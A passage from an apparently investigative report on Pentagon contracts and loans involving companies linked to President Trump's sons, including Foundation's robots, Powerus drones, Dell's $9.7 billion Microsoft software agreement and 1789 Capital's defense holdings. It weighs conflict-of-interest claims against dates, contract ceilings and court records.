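The company says Eric Trump has been an investor since the beginning of 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that he invested before he became chief strategy adviser, a post that The Next Web described in May as recent. The Army award to Boardwalk began more than five years before he invested, and the Navy chose IHMC about four months before he did. The $18 million that NBC Bay Area reported was already in the federal data by late February. If the company's dates are right, he can't have helped win most of this money as an investor or adviser. The dates of Boardwalk's other contracts would make it clearer whether he could have helped win the rest.

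Eric Trump promoted the $24 million deal on Fox Business in April. He said he had seen the robots in action and had invested because the United States had to stay ahead of China, adding, "we must win this race." Senator Elizabeth Warren responded by calling the contracts "corruption in plain sight" and asked, "Is the Pentagon a cash machine for Trump’s kids?" Foundation's spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump and the company shared a goal of bringing manufacturing back to the country.

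Warren's charge is a weak explanation for the existing awards, but it is more persuasive about the orders that Foundation still hopes to win. In February 2026 the company said it was talking with officials tied to the president about a larger military role for its robots, possibly including weapons. It has also talked to the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the border with Mexico. During those talks, one of the president's sons was promoting the product on national television.

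### The Pentagon's rules for an armed robot

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon, which may then choose its own targets. The directive therefore doesn't require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although The Next Web said it does.

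The directive requires more scrutiny as the machine takes over more of the decision. Suppose the Marines put a rifle on a Phantom:

- If a soldier steers the robot remotely and fires the rifle, the weapon is not autonomous, even if software keeps the robot balanced.
- If a soldier picks out a target and the robot walks into position, aims and shoots at that target, the weapon is semi-autonomous. It must pass testing and legal review, but it does not normally need special approval from the Pentagon's leaders.
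- If the robot can choose a target and fire without further human input, it is an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must normally approve it before formal development begins and again before troops use it.

The senior review has exceptions, including for some weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks while a person supervises. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

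Foundation's stated policy is that operators make the final decision on lethal force. But Pathak told CNBC that although some armed versions would wait for a human to confirm, the robots would need to make fully autonomous decisions in some situations where time is short. Robots built to do so would generally need the senior review, while those that carry supplies or inspect equipment would not, because they aren't weapons.

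The Next Web treated the directive as in force in spring 2026 and mentioned no revision. That does not rule out a change later in the year.

### Production plans and unpaid wages

In spring 2026 Foundation was seeking $500 million from investors at a valuation of more than $3 billion. It had raised about $21 million by then. It planned to increase output from 40 robots in 2025 to 10,000 in 2026, a 250-fold increase, and to 50,000 by the end of 2027.

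On July 23 Foundation announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, whose processors it will use in its second model, the Phantom MK-2. The agreement covers parts and joint development, not robot sales. Liu also reported that Foundation planned to charge the government $300,000 per robot and to open a factory in October that could make 5,000 a year.

By December the founders said they planned 5,000 robots in 2027, a tenth of the earlier goal for the end of that year. No independent count of finished robots appears to be public, but court documents suggest a much smaller operation. In 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan to build 100 robots. Baro sued in August 2026 for $1.25 million in unpaid costs, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).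 The MK-2, which The Next Web had expected in the spring, had not debuted publicly by mid-November.

By then the company was short of cash. It failed to pay its staff on October 30, CNBC reported, after Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from it. Employees also lost their health insurance, according to International Business Times UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026). Violante's *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (2026) reported that Pathak fired LeBlanc and four others on November 25.

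LeBlanc sued the company and Pathak in early December. He alleges that Pathak approved the loan to himself in August 2025, when Pathak was the only board member, and used it to buy a house in Sausalito. LeBlanc says that he lost his job for asking about the paperwork and that the company owes about $7 million to vendors and other creditors. According to the complaint, Pathak said the firing was for "embezzlement, misappropriation, or fraud". No court has ruled on either side's accusations.

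On December 7, Foundation Future Industries announced that its largest investor, Dmitriy Chebotarev of Vosht Capital, had joined its board. A second new director, Richie Mathews, will oversee the company's finances and look for a permanent chief financial officer.

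## The Air Force drone orders and the sons' drone companies

The Air Force has bought interceptor drones from Powerus, a Florida company in which both Trump sons hold an indirect stake. It has also given a Powerus subsidiary a contract worth up to $90 million, but initially committed only $98,000. In October 2026, Powerus announced an $82 million order from a federal customer whose identity is unclear. That order could matter more than both awards that drew attention in September.

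### What Powerus makes

Veterans of the Army's Special Operations forces founded Powerus and incorporated it in October 2025. It made drones for spreading fertilizer and putting out forest fires, but by April 2026 it was expanding quickly into military sales and had recently raised $60 million, according to Fortune's *Trump sons to Gulf states* (2026). Much of that growth came from acquisitions. Militarnyi's *Trump’s Sons Invest in Company Aiming to Sell Drones With Ukrainian Technology* reported that Powerus had bought three small companies in six months and planned to build more than 10,000 drones a month.

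EconoTimes' *Powerus Merger Closes as Company Reports U.S. and Overseas Orders* (2026) reports that the company's audited accounts showed no revenue for 2025 and total assets of $642,436 at year-end. Its sales in the first quarter of 2026 were $1.2 million.

Powerus's range now includes the Guardian interceptors, an attack quadcopter called MatrixFold, and drones for use at sea. Janes (2026) reported that the company also agreed in June to explore software that would let its aircraft and boats operate as a swarm. Neither side committed to buy or build anything.

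Brett Velicovich, the co-founder and president of Powerus, is a former Army intelligence analyst. Trump praised his knowledge of drones on Truth Social in July 2025, after Velicovich had discussed them on Fox News and before Powerus existed as a company.

### How an interceptor stops another drone

Chowdhry reported in *Powerus Debuts Guardian-2 Counter-Drone Interceptor After US Air Force Purchase Order* that the Air Force ordered the Guardian-2, a fast, cheap interceptor for use in the Middle East against drones like the Shahed. The Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that flies a long distance and explodes on impact, costs tens of thousands of dollars. A Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million, so an army that relies on Patriots can run out of missiles long before its enemy runs out of drones.

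Suppose a Shahed drone is flying toward an air base. Radar, radio receivers or cameras detect it, and software combines their readings to estimate its position, speed and direction. An operator decides it is hostile and launches an interceptor toward the point where the two should meet. The ground station sends corrections as the target moves. In the last few seconds, a camera or another sensor on the interceptor usually takes over the steering, because small errors in the ground station's estimate could cause a miss. The interceptor then rams the Shahed or explodes beside it.

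Powerus needs partners for part of this process. In April 2026, Digital Force Technologies (2026), a California maker of sensing systems, announced that it would combine its control software with Powerus's interceptors.

AI can distinguish a drone from a bird, track the drone against a cluttered background and keep the interceptor on course if jamming cuts the radio link. A rival manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, uses computer vision and autonomous targeting in its interceptors but leaves decisions about lethal force to people, according to UAS Vision's *Perennial Autonomy Gets $500 Million Pentagon Contract for Advanced C-UAS Systems* (2026). Powerus calls the Guardian-2 "semi-autonomous", so a person presumably still picks the target, but it is unclear which tasks its software performs. Even a version that chose its own targets might be exempt from the Pentagon's senior review under the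 exception for supervised base defenses.

### How the sons' stake works

The brothers' interest in Powerus runs through several companies:

1. The brothers' 12 percent of Dominari Holdings gives them a share in its 90 percent-owned investment firm, American Ventures.
2. An American Ventures fund bought into Aureus Greenway Holdings, a small listed company that ran two golf courses in Florida.
3. Aureus merged with Powerus and took its name. Filings before the merger put the fund's expected stake in the combined company at 9.9 percent.

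The reverse merger closed on October 1, 2026. In a reverse merger, a private company goes public by combining with a company already listed on a stock exchange, without an ordinary public offering. Powerus shares now trade on Nasdaq under the ticker PUSA. Andrew Fox, the chief executive, said the drone market would grow much faster than the golf course market.

Multiplying the three percentages gives a poor estimate of the brothers' interest in Powerus, roughly 1 percent. American Ventures manages other people's money, so its owners would normally receive fees and a share of the profit rather than the fund's whole stake. The brothers may also have their own money in the fund. Bloomberg's *Trump Sons Are Behind a $750 Million Push Into Drone Warfare* (2026) describes them as partners in the fund. The merged company's filings do not give their individual stakes.

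Dominari also benefited from the merger through its investment bank, Dominari Securities, which earns fees for advising on deals and selling shares, regardless of drone sales. The bank advised on the merger and helped sell about $9 million of Aureus shares to private investors, according to Sichenzia Ross Ference Carmel (2026), the law firm that represented it.

In a similar deal, American Ventures held a stake in a listed construction company that merged with XTEND AI Robotics, an Israeli drone maker. The merger took XTEND public in September 2026.

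A financial opinion prepared for the Powerus merger valued the company at between $452 million and $548 million. Its first-quarter sales were too low to justify that valuation, which depends on orders that investors expect later. A large contract ceiling can therefore raise the shares' value well before the military spends much.

### What the government has ordered

Powerus named both sons among its "notable investors" when it announced the merger in March 2026. Its first Air Force order came in April.

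| Order or contract | Date | Stated value | Firm commitment | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian-2 interceptors, Air Force | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Small "aerial-denial" drones, Air Force | July 2026 | Up to $90 million | $98,000 at the start | 10 offers |
| Order under an existing federal contract | October 2026 | $82 million | Not reported | Not reported |

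Massa's *Trump family-backed drone firm signs weapons deal with US* reports that the April purchase followed a demonstration in Arizona and was Powerus's first sale of such a weapon to the U.S. military. The company did not disclose how many it sold or the price. Militarnyi's *Company Linked to Trump's Sons To Supply Interceptor Drones* adds that the military often makes such purchases while still assessing whether a weapon is practical. It is unclear whether competitors took part in the demonstration.

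The Air Force awarded the July contract to Tandem Defense, a Powerus subsidiary. Powerus (2026) described it in an August 4 announcement as a competitively bid contract for Group 1 drones, the Pentagon's smallest class, which generally weigh up to 20 pounds. The announcement does not mention the Guardian. The Air Force can place orders under the contract until July 2028, but Powerus warned investors that the ceiling was "not a guaranteed or committed amount."

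The opening commitment was about a tenth of 1 percent of the ceiling. Contracts of this type must guarantee a minimum purchase, and the $98,000 may cover only that minimum. The ten offers show that other companies could compete, but not how the Air Force compared their prices or equipment.

Powerus announced the $82 million order on October 6. It was the second order under an existing government contract, and the company expects to deliver over several quarters. EconoTimes treats the Air Force award as separate, but an $82 million order would just fit under that award's $90 million ceiling. If the order is part of the Air Force award, the Air Force's commitment rose from $98,000 to about nine-tenths of the ceiling in less than three months. Otherwise, another federal customer has made by far the largest purchase from Powerus so far, with no public account of how it chose the company.

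### Unusual Machines, the earlier case

Donald Trump Jr. has a closer connection to Unusual Machines, a Florida manufacturer of drone parts. He became an adviser in November 2024 and received 200,000 shares that year. Popular Information's *Trump Jr.-backed startup receives $620 million Pentagon loan* reported that the shares were later worth millions, and that he had no notable experience with drones or military contracting when he joined.

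In October 2025 the Pentagon ordered 3,500 drone motors from the company, enough for about 875 quadcopters, which use four motors each. The Army indicated that it planned to buy another 20,000 components in 2026. The company had never won a government contract before the October order, according to ABC News (2026).

Allan Evans, the chief executive of Unusual Machines, said Trump Jr. played no part in winning the order. No published evidence contradicts him. But Trump Jr. later said on his podcast that when he helped screen candidates for Pentagon jobs, he looked for people who wanted to spend more on drones. That gave him a conflict of interest, although he may have believed, as many defense analysts did, that the military needed more cheap drones.

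In 2026, Unusual Machines also won an order worth more than $5 million to supply Powerus with parts, including parts for interceptors, Parameter reported. Particle.news' *Aureus Greenway to Take Powerus Public Through Reverse Merger* lists Unusual Machines among the investors in the $9 million share sale. As a shareholder in Unusual Machines, Trump Jr. can therefore gain from Powerus's success, apart from anything he holds through American Ventures.

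### Why demand for American drones rose

The federal government had begun restricting its use of Chinese drones before Trump returned to office. Congress passed a defense law in 2019 that barred the military from buying them, and extended the ban to other federal agencies in 2023. Manufacturers advertise parts that meet these rules as "NDAA-compliant", after the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense law.

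On June 6, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*. He directed agencies to favor American-made drones where the law allows, ordered aviation regulators to prepare rules for routine flights beyond an operator's sight, and called for more exports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued directives that made it easier for the Pentagon to spend money on drones.

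In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important components unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security judged them safe. Drones need the commission's approval to go on sale because they transmit radio signals. Models it had already approved could stay on the market. The measure covers all foreign manufacturers, while the earlier procurement laws mainly targeted China.

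The Pentagon also became a much larger buyer of drones. It set aside $1.1 billion to build up American production of armed drones, and Powerus was one of dozens of companies competing for the work, according to AP's *Drone Maker Partly Owned by Trump Sons Bids for Pentagon Contracts* (2026). Through the program, called Drone Dominance, the Pentagon aims to buy hundreds of thousands of American-made drones by 2027, TechCentral.ie reported.

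Companies that ABC News did not list among the brothers' investments have won large drone awards in the same period:

- Skydio, a California manufacturer, received an order for reconnaissance drones in December 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025).
- Perennial Autonomy won a three-year contract with a $500 million ceiling for interceptors and other drones, as the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* announced.
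- AeroVironment won a contract for defenses against drones, also worth up to $500 million. The Pentagon awarded it without a competition, according to AeroVironment's *AV Awarded $500 million IDIQ for Support of JIATF-401 Domestic Shield Program* (2026).

The import limits do not explain all of these awards. Skydio was already part of an Army program, and the war with Iran made defenses against drones urgent. Still, the list makes it hard to argue that the administration designed its drone policy for the president's sons. Many companies stood to gain, including theirs and Anduril, a far larger drone maker with ties to Trump Jr.

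The requirements for American-made parts had also significantly hindered the Pentagon's own drone production, according to a Reuters report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump-linked drone firm plans to build Ukrainian military tech in the U.S* (2026).

### The plan to build Ukrainian designs

Powerus wants to use the preference for American factories to sell foreign designs. Reuters reported on September 30 that Powerus was talking to Ukrainian defense companies and hoped to add long-range attack drones. Velicovich said he wanted Powerus to be a "one-stop solution" for the Pentagon, adapting weapons that had worked elsewhere and making them in the United States. He said the Guardian was developed jointly with Ukrainians.

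The plan makes military sense because Ukraine's manufacturers have spent years improving cheap drones in response to Russian attacks and jamming, while American companies have had much less chance to test theirs in combat. Ukrainian companies would gain access to a much richer customer, and Powerus could buy or license a proven design faster than it could develop one.

Powerus's president has also looked for customers and partners abroad. The company has been in talks with Gulf states, has licensed an Indian company to make Guardians for the Indian market, and won a limited order from Pakistan's defense ministry in September. These governments also deal with President Trump on trade and security, so buying from a company linked to his sons could look like a way to please him. No public evidence shows that any of them bought for that reason.

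Keith Kellogg, Trump's former envoy for Ukraine, joined the company's advisory board in March, as Defense One's *Former Trump advisor joins board of Ukraine-focused drone tech company* (2026) reported. Kellogg said it never hurts to have the brothers' name connected with a project, according to *Стартап-разработчик дронов, связанный с сыновьями Трампа, намерен привезти украинские технологии в США*, a fuller account of the Reuters report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН.

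### Powerus's reply and the dates

A Powerus spokesperson told ABC News that "defense procurement is merit-based" and that nobody in the process would risk a career on equipment that did not work. The spokesperson added that neither brother advises Powerus or takes part in its daily business, and that they hold their interest indirectly, through American Ventures. Eric Trump told AP in March that he was proud to invest in companies he believed in.

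No public record shows either brother advising Powerus. However, the spokesperson's description of their interest leaves out Trump Jr.'s connection through Unusual Machines.

The argument about careers is stronger for large orders than for the one in April. The military makes small purchases partly to find out whether a product works, so an official who buys a few interceptors for testing takes little risk. The argument also does not explain how officials choose among products that all work.

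The July contract supports the company's case better, because the Air Force received ten offers and initially committed very little money. Powerus's MatrixFold quadcopter was also not among the leaders in the second phase of Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's main program for attack drones, which suggests that the Trump name does not guarantee success. Velicovich said the program's requirements for resisting electronic jamming were especially hard.

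ABC News pointed out that the first Air Force order came one month after the sons' involvement was announced. That timing is less revealing than it looks, because the fund had invested in Aureus in 2025 and the war with Iran had created an urgent need for cheap interceptors by March. But the announcement does show that the connection was public before the Air Force bought anything.

Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specializes in government ethics, called the April order "corruption" because officials would feel pressure to enrich the president's family, according to SamSearch's *U.S. Air Force Awards Contract to Powerus for Interceptor Drone Development*. Officials could have felt such pressure despite the brothers' denials, but that possibility does not show that the pressure changed the decision.

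Powerus had other connections that could have helped. Charles "CQ" Brown Jr., a former Air Force chief of staff and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, became a senior adviser in March, according to Bloomberg's *General Ousted by Trump Joins Firm Backed by President’s Sons* (2026). Trump had fired him in February 2025, so his appointment looks less like a reward for loyalty than like the common industry practice of hiring retired officers for their knowledge and contacts. Comparing the Guardian's test results and price with those of other interceptors would test the merit claim better than any of these dates. The first thing to establish about the $82 million order is which agency placed it.

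## Dell's $9.7 billion software agreement with the Pentagon

Dell's agreement is by far the largest of the four awards and has the most ordinary explanation. The company held the Navy's previous agreement for Microsoft software, which it won under President Biden, and it probably keeps only a few cents of each dollar the military spends. But the timing is awkward, because the Navy chose Dell on May 14, 2026, six days after Trump told Americans to buy the company's computers and three months after an account in his name bought its shares.

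### What the military is buying

The Pentagon announced the agreement on May 27. It lets the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard order Microsoft products for five years from Dell Federal Systems, Dell's government sales unit. The Department of War's *War Department Signs $9.7B Technology Deal With Dell for Microsoft Services* lists Windows, Office, the Microsoft 365 subscription, cloud services and licenses for software that runs on the military's own machines. According to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Wins $9.7 Billion Defense Deal to Streamline Software Buys* (2026), the licenses cover everyday needs such as email and spreadsheets on classified and unclassified systems.

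No published figure shows how much of the money will go to AI, but the list of products suggests the share is small. The Pentagon technology office's release, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), mentions AI once, as something the cloud subscriptions will help the military deploy.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Inks $9.7B Software Deal With Dell Technologies* quotes the contract announcement, which allows only a "limited scope" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. The Azure portion is meant to help move work to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a separate $9 billion contract through which the Pentagon rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An office that wanted to run its own AI models would need such rented computing, so it would probably use that contract instead.

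If the Pentagon buys AI from Dell, it is more likely to buy an assistant that works inside Office, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The Pentagon hasn't mentioned Copilot in its public descriptions of the agreement, and the full list of several hundred products does not appear to be public.

### The ceiling and the orders so far

The Pentagon values the agreement at approximately $9.7 billion, and no more exact ceiling appears to be public. Reports that put it at about $9 billion understate it by about $700 million. Minburn Technology Group, a rival seller that is suing over the award, valued the agreement at $11.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026). It is unclear how Minburn arrived at that number.

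The previous agreement also had two values. Washington Technology's *Dell added to $2.56B Navy software pact* (2021) gave its potential value as $2.56 billion. The Navy's request for bids estimated purchases of $3.4 billion but did not guarantee that amount.

At least three military customers placed orders in June 2026.

| Customer | Most it can spend | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $1,437,934,084 | $208,823,908 at the start |
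| Defense Logistics Agency | $166,324,187 | Not reported |
| Marine Corps | $110,906,471 | The full amount |

The Air Force figures come from AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract to Dell Federal Systems*. HigherGov's contract database lists the other two orders in *N6600126A0051-SP470126F0149* and *N6600126A0051 M6785426F4057* (2026).

Together the three orders could reach $1.72 billion, or about 18 percent of the ceiling, and the known obligations come to about $320 million, or 3 percent of it. The list is probably incomplete, since the Army and the Navy also depend on Microsoft software and neither has an order on the list.

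*Dell Secures $1.4B USAF Contract for Microsoft 365 Renewal* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Air Force order was a "sole source" purchase, which usually means that an agency did not seek competing offers. The label is less suspicious here than it sounds, because only Dell can fill orders under the agreement and the competition took place earlier, when the Navy chose Dell.

### How much Dell earns

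If the military spent the full $9.7 billion evenly over five years, it would pay Dell $1.94 billion a year, or $485 million a quarter. Mealha's *Dell lands $9.7bn Pentagon contract* cited a forecast that Dell would report about $35 billion in revenue for one quarter, roughly 50 percent more than a year earlier. The $485 million would be about 1.4 percent of that revenue, or about 2 percent of revenue in the same quarter a year before. Dell already sold Microsoft licenses to the military, so much of the agreement isn't new business.

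Dell's profit is much smaller than $9.7 billion, because most of the money goes to Microsoft. If Microsoft charges Dell $97 for a license and Dell charges the Air Force $100, Dell has $3 left to pay the staff who process orders and track licenses, and whatever remains is profit. At that rate, the agreement would leave Dell with $291 million over five years, before those staff costs.

Dell's margin is not public. The 2021 competition for the previous agreement suggests that margins are thin, because both bidders were selling the same Microsoft products and could compete mainly on price. Dell's winning offer was $87 million lower than its rival's, according to the procurement news service PubKGroup. The difference was about 3.4 percent of that agreement's stated value.

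The Next Web's *Pentagon gives Dell a $9.7bn contract to consolidate Microsoft licences* argues that Dell is more than a reseller because it will handle integration, support and license administration. Those services could raise its margin. But the article is wrong to call the agreement a guaranteed revenue stream, since the military does not have to order anything close to the ceiling.

### Where the $422 million saving comes from

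Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the agreement would initially save $422 million a year and that she expected the figure to rise. The agreement replaces dozens of separate contracts. A single large buyer can negotiate lower prices, and central administration makes it easier to find duplicate or unused licenses. Davies also said the agreement involved no new funding, so the $9.7 billion is mostly money the military would have spent on Microsoft products anyway.

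The Pentagon does not appear to have published how it calculated the saving. If $1.94 billion a year is the cost after the saving, the military would otherwise have paid about $2.36 billion a year. The saving would then be about 18 percent, which is a lot for buying the same products from the same vendor.

Collins (2026), in *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*, reported that Oracle's deal also brought existing licenses under one contract, with an expected saving of $441 million over the whole ten years, or about 6 percent. The Pentagon may have had more duplicate Microsoft licenses than Oracle ones to cancel, or officials may have calculated the two savings differently, for example by measuring one against last year's bills and the other against higher bills they expected in the future. Outsiders cannot check the $422 million forecast until the Pentagon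 shows which baseline it used.

### How the Navy chose Dell

The Navy ran the competition for the whole Pentagon. It requested offers on May 5 and chose Dell nine days later, according to the federal court opinion in LAW.co's *Minburn Technology Group, LLC v. United States* (2026).

Each bidder needed its own contract with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which negotiates catalogs of products and prices with suppliers in advance. That contract had to include every Microsoft product the Navy wanted.

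At least three companies made offers: Dell, Minburn and another that the judge did not name. The Next Web listed CDW, Insight and Carahsoft as Dell's competitors, but no public record appears to confirm that any of them bid. Barry Tanner, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, said officials compared the vendors with one another and with GSA prices, and considered their overall value to the department. He did not give the competing prices, so outsiders can't tell whether Dell's offer was the cheapest.

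Nine days is very little time for a purchase of this size. In 2021 the Navy gave bidders almost three weeks to submit offers and took about two months to reach its first decision. The number on the 2026 request ends in 0002, so it may have been an amended version of a request bidders had already seen. A short competition favors the incumbent, which already knows what the customer needs and has most of its prices ready.

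Dell had won the business after a dispute over pricing. In 2021 the Navy first chose Insight Public Sector, which had offered a lower price. Dell complained about Insight's pricing, and the Navy found that Insight had left several required items unpriced. The Navy asked both companies for new offers, and Dell's was cheaper.

Insight sued, alleging among other things that the Navy had unlawfully favored Dell and had failed to investigate a possible violation of the law that protects confidential bid information. The judge twice ordered the Navy to investigate. The Navy concluded that no violation had occurred, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims upheld Dell's award in *Insight Public Sector, Inc. v. USA* (2022), well before Trump returned to office.

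### The lawsuit over the new agreement

Minburn sued in June 2026 and asked the court to stop Dell from carrying out the agreement. Minburn says Dell did not show that all the required products were on its GSA contract and falsely certified that they were.

The dispute over Dell's paperwork could decide whether the company was eligible. The official price list that Dell submitted did not itemize its cloud products or those made by other companies, but Dell offered to email those lists on request. Dell also supplied spreadsheets of Microsoft products, but Minburn says nobody has shown that GSA approved them. A letter in the bid named Dell Corp., not Dell Federal Systems, as the authorized Microsoft reseller, so Minburn argues that Dell Federal may be relying on another part of the company. Dell replied that Minburn had not identified any required product missing from the spreadsheets.

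In August, Judge Loren Smith refused to dismiss the two claims and ordered the Navy to produce records from Dell's GSA contract. He declined to consider Minburn's finding that only 11 of the hundreds of required products appeared in Dell's online catalog. He reasoned that the catalog changes often and that a product missing from it may still be on the contract.

The judge found Minburn's accusation plausible enough to investigate but did not decide whether it was true, and no later ruling appears to be public. In Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (September 17, 2026), the lawyer Zach Prince distinguished errors in an agency's evaluation from misrepresentation by a bidder, both of which Minburn alleges.

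Neither the court's opinion nor Bloomberg Law's report mentions a claim of political pressure. That is modest evidence in the administration's favor, because Minburn wants to overturn the award and its lawyers have seen Navy records that the public has not. But evidence of White House pressure might never appear in a procurement file.

### The dates that drew criticism

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
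| December 2025 | Michael and Susan Dell announce their $6.25 billion pledge at the White House |
| February 10, 2026 | An account in Trump's name buys between $1 million and $5 million of Dell shares |
| May 5 | The Navy requests offers |
| May 8 | Trump tells Americans to "go out and buy a Dell" |
| May 14 | The Navy chooses Dell |
| May 27 | The Pentagon announces the agreement |

In late May, critics measured the time from Trump's remark to the announcement, which came almost three weeks later. According to the court's dates, the decision came much closer to the remark than the announcement did, and the competition was already under way when he spoke.

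The Dells' pledge would put $250 into the "Trump accounts" of roughly 25 million children aged 10 and under, subject to an income limit. Mealha reported that Invest America, the nonprofit leading the program, called the pledge the largest private commitment ever made to American children. Critics regard the accounts as a tax shelter for the wealthy, according to Common Dreams (2026).

Trump linked the pledge to the endorsement. At a Mother's Day event at the White House, he praised the Dells for having "put up a lot of money" for the accounts, described how Michael Dell started out building computers in college, and then urged people to buy them. The donation therefore seems to have helped earn the company free advertising from the president, but his remarks don't show whether it also helped win the agreement.

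Michael Dell also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House on subjects including national security and emerging technologies. The seat gives him access to the administration, but the council does not award contracts, and nothing in the court's account suggests the council had any role in this one.

### What the president's shares gained

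Dell shares cost about $126 when the account bought them in February. By the morning after the announcement, they had reached nearly $318. Common Dreams estimated that Trump could have gained between $1.55 million and $7.74 million on paper, depending on how much he bought and assuming he still held the shares.

Very little of that gain came from the Pentagon's announcement. The share price was already $305 and rose about $13 on the news, which would have been worth roughly $100,000 to $500,000 to Trump. On May 8, the day of his remark, the shares rose about $30, which would have been worth $240,000 to $1.2 million. If he still held them, his endorsement may have added more to the value of his holding than the Pentagon's purchase did. But investors also had good reasons to buy Dell shares that were unrelated to Trump, including the forecast that the company's revenue would grow by half.

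### Whether the timing points to favoritism

Some critics have concluded from these dates that Trump profited from inside knowledge of the agreement. Common Dreams quoted Tommy Vietor, a podcast host who worked on President Obama's National Security Council staff, calling the agreement an example of "insider trading and corruption by Trump himself."

The evidence for insider trading is weak. The account bought the shares 12 weeks before the Navy requested offers. By then, anyone who followed the business could have guessed that the 2021 agreement would be replaced and that Dell would be a strong candidate. With more than 3,600 trades in Trump's accounts that quarter, some purchases were likely to come shortly before good news from the government by chance. The agreement was also too small relative to Dell's revenue to be a good reason to buy the stock.

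Vice President JD Vance has also backed the Trump Organization's account that outsiders manage the investments, telling reporters in May that Trump is "not making these stock trades himself." But this defense covers only the purchase of the shares. On May 8, Trump recommended a company whose shares he could have known he owned. That is a clear conflict of interest regardless of who picked the shares, although federal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president.

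Officials may instead have favored Dell because of its founder's support for Trump. Anyone at the Navy comparing the offers that week could have heard the president praise Dell's products and its founder's generosity. Davies and Tanner both said the process was competitive, but officials can favor one bidder even in a competitive process.

Even so, this agreement looks more like an ordinary decision than the Vulcan loan does. Dell had done this work for years, had won it before under a different president, and faced at least two rivals. No one has reported a call from the White House. The pledge would also have made little financial sense as a way to win this agreement. At the 3 percent margin in the earlier example, Dell's profit would be less than a twentieth of the $6.25 billion the Dells pledged, even if the military spent up to the ceiling. This doesn't show that the pledge was purely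 charitable, because the Dells could still have hoped for goodwill on many other government decisions, from tariffs to taxes.

Dell denies that its politics helped it win, The Next Web reported. The Navy's comparison of the offers would be the best test of that denial. If Dell's offer was the cheapest from an eligible bidder, there would be little reason to suspect favoritism. If a cheaper eligible bidder lost, the Navy would have to justify its choice on grounds other than price, and the nine-day competition would look much worse.

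## The larger awards to Hadrian, Anduril and SpaceX

The September awards tied to the president's sons are much smaller than those going to three other companies that 1789 Capital partly owns. Hadrian builds automated factories, Anduril makes AI-guided weapons, and SpaceX launches rockets. In November 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian, about 24 times the size of Vulcan's. But 1789 seems to own very little of Anduril and SpaceX, and both were federal suppliers long before it invested in them.

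| Company | Award | Date | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian | Army factory in Texas | March 2026 | $39.2 million | Obligation |
| Hadrian | Navy submarine-parts factories | March 2026 | $900 million | Commitment that depends on performance |
| Hadrian | Pentagon loan | Under discussion | $15 billion, which the Pentagon disputes | Proposal |
| Anduril | Army purchasing agreement | March 2026 | $20 billion | Ceiling over ten years |
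| Anduril | Maryland submarine-parts plant | October 2026 | $2.9 billion | The Navy's promised share of the cost |
| SpaceX | Space Force launches | April 2025 | About $5.9 billion | Expected value of 28 launches |

### Whose money the reported sums are

News stories have sometimes credited 1789 with the whole amount of a venture capital round that many investors funded. ABC News wrote that the firm "claimed a major stake" in Anduril from a $2.5 billion investment in June 2025, but that was the total for the round. Mathews (2025) reported that Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, led the round and put in $1 billion. ION Analytics names 1789 only as a participant. The round valued Anduril at $30.5 billion, so the round's investors together bought about 8 percent of the company.

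1789 has not disclosed how much it contributed. It typically puts $5 million to $50 million into each investment and takes only minority positions, according to two people familiar with the firm cited in Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025). An investment of $50 million would have bought about 0.16 percent of Anduril.

ABC News made a similar claim about Hadrian, reporting a "$391 million 1789 Capital investment" in early 2026. That figure is again probably the total for the round, not 1789's share. Cooley, a law firm that advised Hadrian, reported in *Hadrian Partners With T. Rowe Price to Accelerate the Reindustrialization of America* (2026) that accounts advised by T. Rowe Price led a January financing. It listed 1789 as one of eight other named participants. The financing valued Hadrian at $1.6 billion, so $391 million would have bought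 almost a quarter of the company. An investor putting in that much would normally have led the round.

For SpaceX, the reported sum does seem to be 1789's own money. Sludge (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the firm had put more than $50 million into SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX was then worth roughly $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Donald Trump Jr.’s Big Plans to Monetize MAGA Take Shape at 1789* (2025). Even if all $50 million had gone to SpaceX, 1789 would have owned about 0.014 percent of the company.

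The typical range may now be out of date, because 1789's assets have roughly tripled since Reuters reported that range, and the firm can afford larger investments. It may have made one in Hadrian's August 2026 round.

### Hadrian's factories and its first contracts

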